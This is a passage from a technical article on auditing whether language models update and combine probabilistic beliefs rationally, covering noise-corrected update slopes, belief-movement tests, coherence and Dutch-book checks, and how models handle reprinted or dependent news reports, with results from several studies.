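The noise in a current model can be much smaller. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026), five complete runs of a GPT-5.4 forecasting system on the same 50 questions gave probabilities with an average standard deviation of 0.041 per question. With the same spread of true priors, noise of about that size would produce a slope of only −0.03. But if the true priors were all close to 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.08, the slope would be about −0.20. The test is therefore more reliable when the claims have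 widely spread priors.

A second, independent reading of the prior removes the bias. The auditor uses the first reading to calculate the change and the second to predict it:

corrected slope = Cov(change, second reading) ÷ Cov(first reading, second reading)

The noise in the second reading is unrelated to the noise in the change, so it no longer creates a false relationship. If a model overreacts with a true slope of −0.20 and the noise is 0.10, the simple regression gives −0.31 and the corrected one gives −0.20. Averaging the two readings helps less because it only halves the noise variance, which would still leave the perfect updater with a slope of −0.07.

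*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* applies this correction, using the model's credence from one step earlier as the second reading. For a simulated agent that followed Bayes' rule but reported its credences with noise, the uncorrected slope was −0.035 and the corrected slope was 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero. The experimenters then studied five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as they chose batches of experiments and received the results. The corrected slopes were negative at every step, whether the prompt named the chemicals, gave only their properties, or replaced them with unrelated words such as types of car and bird.

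These results have the opposite sign to those of He and colleagues, but the two studies don't conflict, because one measured models thinking without new information and the other measured models receiving data. The same model could become more convinced of a view while reasoning and then abandon it too quickly when it receives data.

### Overconfidence makes good updates predictable

The slope can mislead even when the readings are exact. The martingale property applies to the model's own expectations, but an audit measures actual outcomes. If a model's priors don't match how often its claims are true, even justified updates become predictable.

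Suppose a model gives half of its claims a credence of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, but 70% of the first group and 30% of the second are true. It then gets a source that always reveals the truth, and it believes the source completely. The average credence in the first group falls from 0.9 to 0.7, and in the second it rises from 0.1 to 0.3:

slope = (−0.2 − 0.2) ÷ (0.9 − 0.1) = −0.5

The updates would look to the auditor like severe overreaction, although every one was correct. An underconfident model would appear to have the opposite fault. If claims it assigned a probability of 0.6 were true 80% of the time and claims it assigned 0.4 were true 20% of the time, the same source would give a slope of 2, which would suggest extreme entrenchment.

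Weak sources cause much less distortion because they correct little of the overconfidence. With the news search from the drug example, the overconfident model's slope would be only −0.013. The problem is most serious for tools that settle a question, such as a calculator or an official database.

Overconfident priors could also explain some of the apparent overreaction in the biochemical experiments. When the models first received real data, their credences moved about three times as much as they did at later updates. This could be overreaction, but it could also be a reasonable response from models that started out too confident.

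An auditor can use claims with known answers to distinguish a bad prior from bad updating. The auditor measures how often claims at each prior are true, then calculates the slope that correct updating would produce. In the example with priors of 0.9 and 0.1, an observed slope of −0.5 would be evidence of a bad prior and good updating, while −0.7 would suggest that the updates were also faulty.

### Letting the model supply the evidence

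The calibration problem disappears if the model generates the evidence itself, because the data then follow its own expectations. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) used this approach to study in-context learning, in which a model learns from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights.

Falck and colleagues illustrate the test with a headache drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. A model could predict the next patient's result directly, or it could first invent results for other missing patients and then make the prediction. The invented results add no information about the drug, so the second prediction, averaged over many invented sets, should match the first. If it doesn't, the model is treating its own inventions as evidence, a fault they call "introspective hallucination".

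The experiments used simulated coin tosses, numbers drawn from a bell curve, and short descriptions of patients' symptoms and diseases. After seeing 50 coin tosses, most models behaved like a Bayesian reference model while generating another 25. GPT-4 was the main exception. Violations became more common when the models generated 100 tosses. On the bell-curve numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the only models tested on the patient descriptions, and both failed. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models was not Bayesian.

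The study acknowledges that long sequences are a harsh test. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 22% chance of going wrong at least once in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100. The models tested are also several generations old, so the study is now useful mainly for its method.

*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to ordinary multiple-choice questions. Llama 3.1 8B answered the same question many times in a row, with its earlier answers visible. Its average probabilities drifted for roughly the first five answers and then settled. Fine-tuning greatly reduced the drift, and so did starting the list with five answers the model had given independently. Stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but don't guarantee it, since individual runs could still move predictably. The early drift occurred without any outside information.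 An agent that sees its previous answers after each search may drift in the same way, and the auditor could mistake this for a response to the articles.

### How far a path of credences should move

An agent that searches several times produces a path of credences instead of a single change. The forecasting agent in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, for example, records an updated probability with every tool call. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, developed a test for such paths. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in credence, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 0.50 and zero at 0 and 1. For a Bayesian:

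expected movement = expected reduction in uncertainty

In other words, someone who keeps changing their mind should, on average, be getting closer to certainty. The proof takes one line of algebra. If a credence moves from p to q, then:

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The left side is the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty. Under the martingale property, q equals p on average, so the right side averages zero.

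In the drug example, a model that starts at 0.30 should go to 0.56 if the search finds an article, which happens 16% of the time, and to 0.25 otherwise. Its average movement and average reduction in uncertainty are both 0.013. The model that jumps to 0.90 has an average movement of 0.060 and an average reduction of 0.038, so it moves about 1.6 times as much as it should for the certainty it gains.

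A single path is weak evidence of excessive movement, because a Bayesian who receives conflicting reports will sometimes move much more than their uncertainty falls. Suppose a model's credence goes from 0.5 to 0.8, back to 0.5 and up to 0.8 again. The movement is 3 × 0.09, or 0.27, while uncertainty falls only from 0.25 to 0.16, a reduction of 0.09. A Bayesian could follow the same path. Augenblick and Rabin give a simple case with two reports, each correct 75% of the time. If the reports disagree, a credence of 0.50 goes to 0.75 or 0.25 and back, for a movement of 0.125 and no reduction in uncertainty. If they agree, the movement is 0.085 and the reduction is 0.16. The reports disagree 37.5% of the time, so movement and uncertainty reduction both average 0.10.

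A single path counts as evidence only in extreme cases. For example, a Bayesian who starts at 0.50 and eventually learns the truth has at most a 5% chance of moving more than about 2.07 in total. Other cases require averages over many paths, and Augenblick and Rabin suggest using the standard statistical test on these only when total movement across all paths is at least 3. A model that updated correctly in the drug example would need about 230 searches to reach that total.

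The test can show that something is wrong without identifying the cause. Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who gave the wrong weight to their prior or to the evidence. These weights correspond to a and b in the regression on log odds. Each simulated person received 20 reports that were correct 75% of the time and then learned the truth. The table shows movement divided by the reduction in uncertainty, which should be 1.

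| Weight | Applied to the prior (a) | Applied to the evidence (b) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2.44 | 0.73 |
| 0.85 | 1.66 | 0.84 |
| 0.95 | 1.14 | 0.95 |
| 1.05 | 0.92 | 1.05 |
| 1.15 | 0.87 | 1.16 |
| 1.25 | 0.90 | 1.27 |

Giving the prior too little weight has a much larger effect than giving the evidence too much, because the person partly forgets earlier reports at every step. A ratio of 1.15 could come from either mistake.

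Noise also inflates movement, by twice its variance at each step. With a standard deviation of 0.04, that adds 0.0032, about a quarter of the justified movement in the drug example. It is best to measure the noise with repeated readings and subtract its effect. The biochemical study instead estimates noise from the tendency of successive changes to reverse each other. This works for a rational agent, but a model whose beliefs really do swing back and forth produces the same pattern. For the path 0.5, 0.8, 0.5, 0.8, this correction would turn an excess of 0.06 per step into a deficit of 0.12.

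The test misses some errors. At a credence of 0.50, the factor 2p − 1 is zero, so any update passes. A model that raised every claim from 0.50 to 0.75 would never fail, although its average change in credence would reveal the error. A model that ignored every article would also pass. But the test can catch errors that calibration misses. For example, a forecaster who uses only the latest report can be perfectly calibrated even though their credences keep swinging back and forth indefinitely.

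People also fail this test. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 forecasters who predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found that their beliefs moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. In another of their datasets, movement and uncertainty reduction nearly balanced overall, but only because early overreaction offset later underreaction. An auditor studying long search paths should therefore test the early and late searches separately.

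## Checking that credences in related claims fit together

A model's credences can conflict with each other at a single moment, as when it gives 0.56 to the drug claim and 0.70 to its negation. An auditor can detect this without knowing whether the drug works or how strong the article was, so these checks suit open questions like the one about dementia.

### Six checks

Let P be the claim that the drug lowers the risk of dementia, and Q the claim that the regulator approves it for that use before 2030. Suppose the model has a credence of 0.50 in P and 0.45 in Q.

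| Check | Rule | What it requires here |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | A claim and its negation add up to 1 | "Not P" gets 0.50 |
| Paraphrase | Claims with the same meaning get the same credence | A rewording of P gets 0.50 |
| Implication | A claim is no more probable than anything it implies | "The drug affects the risk of dementia" gets at least 0.50 |
| Conjunction | "Both" is no more probable than either claim, and no less probable than their sum minus 1 | "P and Q" gets between 0 and 0.45 |
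| Disjunction | "At least one" equals the sum of the two minus "both" | "P or Q" gets 0.95 minus the credence in "P and Q" |
| Conditional probability | "Both" equals P multiplied by Q given P | "P and Q" gets 0.30 if Q given P gets 0.60 |

The conditional check can catch errors that the conjunction check misses. A credence of 0.40 in "P and Q" passes the conjunction check, because it is below 0.45. It fails the conditional check if the model also gives 0.60 to Q given P, because 0.50 × 0.60 is 0.30. (All of these credences come from the same moment, unlike the earlier test of a conditional credence against a later update.)

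A bookmaker can turn this conflict into a certain profit by trading with the model at its own prices:

- The bookmaker sells the model a ticket worth $100 if P and Q are both true, for $40.
- The bookmaker buys a ticket worth $60 if P is true, for $30.
- The bookmaker buys a ticket worth $100 if Q is true, for $60, and gets the $60 back if P is false.

| Outcome | Ticket on both | Ticket on P | Ticket on Q given P | Total |
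|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug works and the regulator approves it | −$60 | +$30 | +$40 | +$10 |
| The drug works and the regulator doesn't approve it | +$40 | +$30 | −$60 | +$10 |
| The drug doesn't work | +$40 | −$30 | $0 | +$10 |

The gain is $10 on a $100 ticket, or 0.10 per unit, which is the gap between 0.40 and 0.30. If the credence in "P and Q" were too low instead, the bookmaker would reverse the trades. The bets don't show which credence to change. Lowering the credence in "P and Q" to 0.30 would remove the conflict, but so would raising the credence in Q given P to 0.80.

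### Scoring violations as market profits

The bookmaker's gain grows with the size of the tickets, so it can't serve as a score without some limit. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, introduced a measure in which the price moves as the trader buys. A trader who moves the price of a claim from p to p′ earns ln(p′/p) if the claim is true and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it is false. The score is the largest total profit that the trader can guarantee. For credences of p in a claim and n in its negation, it is:

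score = −2 ln [√(p(1 − n)) + √((1 − p)n)]

Credences of 0.50 and 0.60 score 0.010, which is roughly Paleka and colleagues' threshold for a violation. Credences of 0.89 and 0.01 also add up to a total that is 0.10 away from 1, but they score 0.057 because errors near 0 and 1 count for more on a logarithmic scale. The example with P and Q scores 0.011, and the trader there moves the three prices to consistent values of about 0.53, 0.65 and 0.35.

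The measure puts all the checks in one unit, so an auditor can add up violations of different kinds. Paleka and colleagues applied it to the six checks above and four related ones. They took questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated others from news articles. GPT-4o then combined the questions into linked groups, such as P, Q given P, and "P and Q". To avoid combining unrelated questions, such as ones about SpaceX's value and Sri Lanka's rice harvest, a model rated how relevant 2,000 candidate pairs were to each other, and the top 200 went into each check. Another model call rejected groups without the intended logical relation. Each forecaster answered every question separately.

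The table shows the correlation across models between average violations and forecasting error, as measured by the Brier score. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters also tended to be less accurate. The last column shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed each check.

| Check | Correlation, site questions | Correlation, news questions | o1-mini failures, site and news (%) |
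|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41 and 66 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 | 24 and 23 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58 and 52 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 56 and 53 |
| Implication | 0.51 | 0.21 | 27 and 18 |
| Disjunction | 0.20 | 0.02 | 65 and 57 |

The conditional check correlated most strongly with accuracy, perhaps because a model can't pass it just by recognising the word "not". But the correlations are based on at most 15 forecasters, and they partly reflect that more capable models do better at both tasks.

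A further experiment suggests that making a forecaster more consistent doesn't by itself make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked GPT-4o-mini several linked questions and replaced its answer with the price a trader would have moved it to by exploiting inconsistencies among the answers. The new forecaster became more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but it did not reliably improve on other checks or make more accurate forecasts.

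### Searching every combination of bets

Separate checks can miss conflicts that involve many claims at once. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of credences is coherent if and only if no combination of bets guarantees a loss. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that because this condition is both necessary and sufficient, a model that passes the test has satisfied everything coherence requires of those answers.

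Andrews and Sarkar (2026) ran this test in *Dutch Books for Language Models* with a linear program, a standard method for finding the best choice under constraints. They capped the total stake at one unit instead of letting prices move. The guaranteed profit then equals the smallest change that would make the credences coherent, measured by the credence that has to move furthest. A profit of 0.05 means that the credences can be made coherent without moving any of them by more than 0.05, and that no smaller limit would work.

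Researchers asked 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, about the next day's return on a stock. Each model saw the previous 60 daily returns and gave probabilities for 14 events built from four ranges of returns, each in a separate session. The sample covered 100 combinations of stock and date, and the whole study collected 365,100 answers. In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return in one range, 0.3833 to the next range and 0.8167 to a return in either. The last probability should have been the sum of the first two, 0.7833. Someone betting against the model at these probabilities, with a third of a unit on each bet, would be guaranteed a profit of 0.011.

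The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but the models ranked similarly on both measures (a rank correlation of 0.91).

In further experiments on GPT-OSS-120B, naming the company raised incoherence a little, and adding a news headline about it raised it substantially. Irrelevant notes, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70%, also raised incoherence, in some cases about tenfold. Randomness was not the main cause, since 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs. Asking about all 14 events in one request removed almost all of the incoherence.

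### A model built to return probabilities

Some models return a probability instead of text, and a program may act on it without a person looking at it. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) compared one such model, TypeSafe's Jev, with Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary open-weight language model. They used 100 pairs of sentences and 60 medical research questions, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For the medical questions, the labels were affirmative, negative and inconclusive. The models judged whether each label applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. They also judged which of the three applied.

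This gave 480 pairs, each a statement and its negation. The table shows how far the sum of the two probabilities was from 1, and how often both were above 0.50 or both were below it.

| | Jev | Qwen, token probabilities | Qwen, stated numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Pairs with "yes" to both | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with "no" to both | 1 | 196 | 10 |

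Jev came closest to coherence, but its distance from coherence was still about five times the 0.013 that the same repeat noise would produce in a coherent model. It also gave slightly too much probability to each single label, so its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average. Checking only negations would have underestimated this problem, because the excess counts once in a negation pair but three times in a set of three labels.

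Li, He and Li also tested whether confusing double negatives, such as "not contradiction", explained Qwen's poor result. Without those labels, the average distance for its token probabilities rose to 0.385, so the double negatives did not explain it. The reading method mattered more, as Qwen tended to reject both statements when read through token probabilities and to accept both when it stated numbers. This suggests that some of the incoherence came from the method rather than any underlying judgement.

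### Comparing incoherence before and after the source

In an audit, it is useful to measure how much the model's incoherence changes when it receives the new source. Suppose the model reads the encouraging article and raises its credence in the central claim from 0.30 to the correct 0.56, but leaves its other credences unchanged.

| Claim | Before | After | What 0.56 in the first claim requires |
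|---|---|---|---|
| The drug lowers the risk of dementia | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| The drug does not lower the risk | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| The drug affects the risk, up or down | 0.45 | 0.45 | At least 0.56 |
| The drug lowers the risk by at least 20% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.28, if half of effective drugs do this well |

The first set of credences is coherent. In the second, the credences in the claim and its negation add up to 1.26, so the guaranteed profit per unit staked rises from 0 to 0.13. The central claim also now has a higher credence than the weaker claim it implies.

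The possible inconsistency in the last row is harder to detect. A credence of 0.15 in the stronger claim breaks no rule by itself, because it is below the model's 0.56 credence that the drug works. The auditor also has to ask the model how probable a reduction of at least 20% is if the drug works. If the model still answers 0.50, its credence in the stronger claim should have risen to 0.28. If the article reported a small effect and the model now answers 0.27, then 0.15 is correct. The claim set should therefore include conditional questions as well as the neighbours chosen earlier.

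The auditor needs an estimate of the article's likelihood ratio to tell whether the central claim moved too far or its consequences too little. Here the ratio supports a credence of 0.56 in the central claim, so the consequences moved too little. Without that estimate, the auditor can report only that the changes don't fit together.

Models sometimes change a belief without updating what follows from it. *DeltaLogic* (2026) makes small edits to the premises of logic problems and tests whether a model's conclusion changes when it should. Some small models kept the old conclusion, while others became uncertain. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's beliefs stay consistent as its context grows. They used questions on which any answer could be correct, so that a lack of skill would not look like inconsistency.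 Larger size alone did not make models more consistent, though further training on code and mathematics helped.

An agent made of several components can also become incoherent when the components' estimates conflict. In *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, Kotawala (2026) describes four specialist components that each estimated the chance that the year's largest stock-market launch by a US AI startup would come from a different sector. The four sectors covered every possibility, but the probabilities added up to 2.50 instead of 1 because each component made its estimate without information about the others. Retrieving documents did not repair such conflicts in Kotawala's experiments. An auditor should therefore check the whole system's reported probabilities, even if each tool's output is coherent.

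Credences have to be measured the same way before and after the model sees the source. *From Prompts to Posteriors* reports that when models gave probabilities for related forecasting questions in separate conversations, almost every combination of model and coherence rule produced violations in more than half of cases. Within a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 31B in one case out of 30. An auditor who measured the priors in separate conversations and the posteriors in one would probably see incoherence fall even if the source had no effect. Separate conversations are the stricter test because the model can't adjust one answer to fit another.

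The auditor must also keep the set of claims fixed, because adding claims can never lower the profit that Andrews and Sarkar calculate.

### Why a rise is a warning and a fall is no acquittal

A rise in incoherence may have little to do with what the source reported. If irrelevant articles raise the average profit from 0.02 to 0.05 and relevant ones raise it to 0.09, only the last 0.04 is likely to come from the content. Noise can also produce a rise. When two readings each have a standard deviation of 0.05, a perfectly coherent model's readings will differ from a total of 1 by 0.056 on average, so a source that makes the answers more variable will make them look less coherent.

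Even a justified update can increase measured inconsistency. Jev's credences in a claim and its negation should sum to 1, but the sum was off by an average of 0.142 when its credence was within 0.20 of 0.50, compared with 0.018 when it was at least 0.40 away. A good article that moves a model's credence from 0.05 to 0.40 therefore moves it into a range where violations are larger. Control claims with similar credences both before and after the change help to separate this effect from a failure to update related claims.

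A fall in incoherence is even weaker evidence, because a model can be coherent and wrong. Suppose a misleading article leads the model to assign 0.95 to the central claim, 0.05 to its negation and 0.97 to the weaker claim. These credences pass every check, although the article deserved little weight. A model that made an unjustified change and updated all its related credences to match would do better on these tests than one that made a justified change but failed to update a few of them.

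Incoherence is especially easy to miss when credences are extreme. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) asked a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model two-step questions, then gave it the answer to the first step. This can only make a question easier, so confidence should not fall. Stated confidence fell in 4.9% of cases, while confidence measured by answer frequency fell in 31.0%. But nearly all the stated values were close to 1, and 1 × 1 = 1 satisfies the conditional check whatever the questions are. The calibration error of stated confidence was about three times that of the frequency-based measure.

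Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, found a similar problem after training models to avoid exploitable credences. The first version of the training greatly reduced incoherence on negations, but half the runs ended in uninformative answers. Adding a penalty for poor calibration fixed this in the smaller models, but a 7-billion-parameter model with near-zero incoherence still had near-maximal confidence on most questions.

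A model can also pass these checks by hedging. If it gives 0.50 to every claim and its negation, it satisfies the negation and paraphrase rules. If it always gives 1/3 to each of three labels, it satisfies every rule in the study of Jev. The auditor should therefore report the distribution of credences alongside any fall in incoherence. If the share of answers above 0.95 has doubled, the fall probably reflects overconfidence or rounding, and it is weak evidence of whether the model used the source well.

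### Could the wording be to blame?

A model with coherent beliefs could still fail any of these tests because of how the questions are worded. For example, "The drug does not lower the risk" may be harder to process than the positive version, or may suggest a sceptical speaker. Matta and colleagues accept that a violation shows only that either the beliefs are incoherent or the method fails to measure them faithfully.

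Dragonevskiy gives a reason to expect that any model that predicts text well will change its credence in a claim with the wording of the question. Suppose half of all authors write that a drug works and half that it doesn't, and that believers write 60% of the formal texts and 40% of the informal ones. A perfect predictor of text would then give the claim a probability of 0.60 after a formal question and 0.40 after an informal one. Both are correct predictions of text, but a user's choice of style is not evidence about the drug, and a bookmaker could buy a bet on the claim from the model at 0.40, sell it back at 0.60 and keep the difference. More data or a larger model would not remove the gap, because ordinary training never rewards a model for answering the two questions alike.

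Comparing paraphrases helps to separate the effect of wording from a failure of logic. If a model's credences in two positive wordings of a claim differ by as much as its credences in the claim and its negation miss summing to 1, there is no sign of a special failure of logic. The study of Jev had no separate paraphrase control, but its two wordings of a negated claim ("not X" and "either Y or Z") differed by 0.060, almost the same as the negation error of 0.064. The 31.0% violation rate for answer frequency may also reflect wording, since those frequencies differed by an average of 0.163 between paraphrases.

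The auditor can average each claim over several wordings before running the checks, which removes the part of the wording effect that varies between versions. Repeating the checks with a second reading method would expose errors like those in Qwen's token probabilities. A constant wording effect also largely cancels out when the auditor compares credences from before and after the article. If the negation always scores 0.10 too high, the credences in the claim and its negation add up to 1.10 before the article and should still do so afterwards. A rise to 1.26 would need another explanation, unless the wording effect grows as the credences approach 0.50, which the auditor can check with the control claims.

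If wording explains the incoherence, the new source did not cause it, but the answers are still a problem for users. One doctor who asks whether the drug works and another who asks whether it fails could get incompatible advice from the same model.

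## Checking the effect of copies, order and source labels

A model with coherent credences can still count one news agency story three times because three websites reprinted it. An auditor can test for such mistakes by changing one feature of the evidence and comparing the model's answers, without knowing an article's exact likelihood ratio. Adding an exact copy of an article or changing the order of the articles should not affect the model's credences, and an article should change them less when it is attributed to a less reliable source.

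These mistakes can be large. In the drug example, one story justifies a credence of 0.56, but three reprints counted as independent would give 0.92. The auditor can express an error of this kind as a number of extra reports:

extra reports = (log odds after three copies − log odds after one) ÷ (log odds after one − prior log odds)

When a model sees three copies of one story, its score is the number of additional reports it counts the two extra copies as. The correct score is 0, and a model that treats every reprint as new evidence scores 2. If a model's credence goes from 0.30 to 0.56 after one copy and to 0.75 after all three, it scores 0.77. A model that reads only the first article also scores 0, so the auditor should add a test condition with three independent reports, where credence ought to rise further after the first report.

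### Three reprints of one story

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection it came from. Most of the copies they examined were agency stories, articles shared between papers with the same owner, or syndicated pieces.

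They then tested whether four models treat copies of a report as confirmation. The models judged 80 false claims about invented people, so the reports, which came from invented outlets, were almost their only evidence. Without a report, no model accepted more than about 1% of the claims. The table shows the percentage accepted with different reports.

| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
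|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| Three copies, three outlets | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| Five copies | 55 | 78 | 100 | 86 |
| Ten copies | 44 | 50 | 100 | 85 |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0 | 62 | 100 | 61 |
| Three different wordings | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Three copies and a note that they are one source | 74 | 82 | 79 | 0 |

Three copies of a report had a large effect on the two small models, Llama and phi4. The increases in belief for the Gemini models were not statistically significant, and Flash believed nearly everything after a single report. Llama seems to have responded to the number of outlet names, since three copies from one outlet did not persuade it of any claim. phi4 responded to both the names and the repetition.

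The note about the shared source should have returned each model to its one-report rate. It had no significant effect on Llama or phi4, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose one-report rate was 64%, accepted nothing. Gemini also rejected every true claim about invented people. Metales and colleagues conclude that it treated the note as a warning and did not count sources. An auditor who checked only whether the note lowered acceptance would have counted Gemini's result as a success.

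Acceptance rates can exaggerate a change in belief. If a model's credence in many similar claims rises from 0.45 to 0.55, its answers could all change from "false" to "true". Allowing the answer "unsure" reduces this problem, and with that option phi4 still went from accepting 33% of the claims after one report to 96% after three copies. Measuring the model's credences directly would show how much they changed.

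The small models accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three, and the reason is unclear. Length doesn't explain it for phi4, which accepted 93% of claims when three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports. Identical text can be a reason for suspicion. Phi4's acceptance of three copies also fell, from 90% to 55%, when they carried the names of Reuters, AP and BBC News, rivals that rarely publish the same words.

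*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) separated the effect of repetition from that of the number of sources more cleanly. Thirteen open-weight models read two conflicting tables about a fictional person, place or organisation, one from a government agency and one from a social media user, and chose which value was right. All else being equal, they tended to choose the agency's value. Repeating the social media user's table word for word, under the same username, shifted the probability of their answers by an average of 30 percentage points, enough to reverse the preference. Naming a second user who agreed, without repeating the table, shifted it by only 6 points. This is nearly the opposite of what the evidence supports, because only the second user could have added new information.

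Instructing models to weigh credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually didn't restore the original preference. Fine-tuning worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer whether or not a table was repeated. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this fine-tuning cut the effect of repetition by almost 80% for kinds of source that the model had not seen in training.

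Removing duplicates before the model reads them avoids having to persuade it to ignore them. In a simulated news stream, Metales and colleagues showed each model only the earliest report from each group of copies. This lowered the share of copied lies that the models accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, and the share of truths they accepted by at most 4.2 points. The text-comparison software caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the copies that a language model had reworded.

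A second detector checked each report for names, numbers and quotations that were missing from the earlier one. It caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 independent reports. But it recognised 17% of the articles that journalists had based on a shared source, because journalists usually add details. An audit should therefore include reworded copies as well as exact ones. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), paraphrased repeats often persuaded models nearly as much as separate documents did.

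### Reports that are partly independent

Many reports are only partly independent of each other. For example, three research teams might analyse the same patient records. Each team can correct mistakes in the others' analyses, but an error in the records affects all three. Together, their reports should count for less than three independent reports, but usually for more than one.

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, from November 2026, measures how models handle such cases against exact answers. Each test case has a hidden fact that is either true or false, with a stated prior of 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75. Two sources each have a view of the fact, and each source produces three reports. A source is right with probability a, and a report misstates its source's view with probability e. The experimenters chose a and e so that a single report was always right 65% of the time:

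a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = 0.65

They could then vary how strongly the reports from one source depended on each other without changing the quality of any single report. They measured this dependence as the correlation between the correctness of two reports from the same source. At 0, all the errors arise in the individual reports, while at 1 they all come from the source, so its later reports add nothing.

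| Dependence | a | e | Value of three agreeing reports | Correct credence if all six reports say "true" (prior 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.350 | 3.00 reports | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 0.749 | 0.199 | 1.70 reports | 0.89 |
| 0.6 | 0.688 | 0.101 | 1.27 reports | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.650 | 0.000 | 1.00 report | 0.78 |

The fourth column compares likelihood ratios on the log scale. At a dependence of 0.3, the chance of three "true" reports is 0.387 if the fact is true and 0.135 if it is false, a ratio of 2.87. One "true" report has a ratio of 0.65 ÷ 0.35, or 1.86. The natural logarithms are 1.05 and 0.62, so the three reports provide as much evidence as 1.70 independent ones. If a source's three reports split two to one, they provide exactly as much evidence as one report for the majority side, at every level of dependence below 1.

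Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna each answered 2,976 of these cases, 744 at each level of dependence. Opus and Sol gave the exact posterior, to within 0.001, in all but one or two cases. Haiku gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level. It treated three of them as worth 3.9, 2.6, 2.2 and 2.9 independent reports as dependence rose. Luna stayed too close to the prior. Opus and Sol used a low level of reasoning and the other two used none, which fits the earlier finding that models update better when they can write out the steps. But these are different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

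### Why counting each source once helped some models and harmed others

The experimenters also tried a common remedy for double counting. They told each model to count only the earliest report from each source, and to count it once. The table shows how much this reduced the average squared distance between the model's answer and the exact posterior. A negative number means the answers got worse.

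| Dependence | Opus and Sol | Haiku | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.044 | −0.030 | +0.014 |
| 0.3 | −0.023 | −0.007 | No clear change |
| 0.6 | −0.012 | +0.010 | No clear change |
| 1 | 0.000 | +0.030 | No clear change |

The instruction is correct only when the reports are fully dependent. At the three lower levels of dependence, a model that follows it perfectly discards useful reports and will have an average squared error of about 0.045, 0.023 and 0.012. At those levels, the instruction helps a model only if its error without the instruction was larger.

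Opus and Sol had almost no errors to correct, and because they followed the instruction exactly, they took on all of its error. The loss of 0.044 is substantial, about a third of the Brier score of 0.133 that even perfect answers would get in these cases. The instruction increased Haiku's error at zero dependence, where it was originally 0.014, but reduced it from 0.031 to 0.001 at full dependence.

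The instruction improved Luna's answers at zero dependence, even though Luna mostly failed to follow it. In the 415 cases where the instruction called for an answer different from the prior, Luna gave that answer once. Its original error, 0.079, was so large that a small move away from the prior reduced it. Whether a model follows an instruction about evidence is therefore a poor guide to whether the instruction helps. An auditor can instead compare the model's Brier scores with and without the instruction on claims whose answers are known.

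A gentler note explained that a copy adds nothing, that different reports from one source may add something, and that the model should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. It worsened results by at most 0.0002 for any of the four models. It also helped less, improving Haiku's results at full dependence by 0.003, compared with 0.030 for the strict instruction. Another rule, one majority vote per source, would worsen results by 0.019 at zero dependence for a model that followed it perfectly, less than half the harm from using only the earliest report.

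Opus and Sol earned their near-perfect scores with a prompt that gave the prior, a, e and the level of dependence, and identified the source of every report. When the experimenters withheld a and e and described the dependence only in words, Opus matched the full-information posterior in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435. Both had matched it in all 998 with the original prompt. Some mismatch was unavoidable, because the models no longer had all the information behind that posterior. A real search result supplies even less, so the near-perfect scores show that these models can do the calculation, but not that they would notice three articles drawing on the same records.

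### Changing the order

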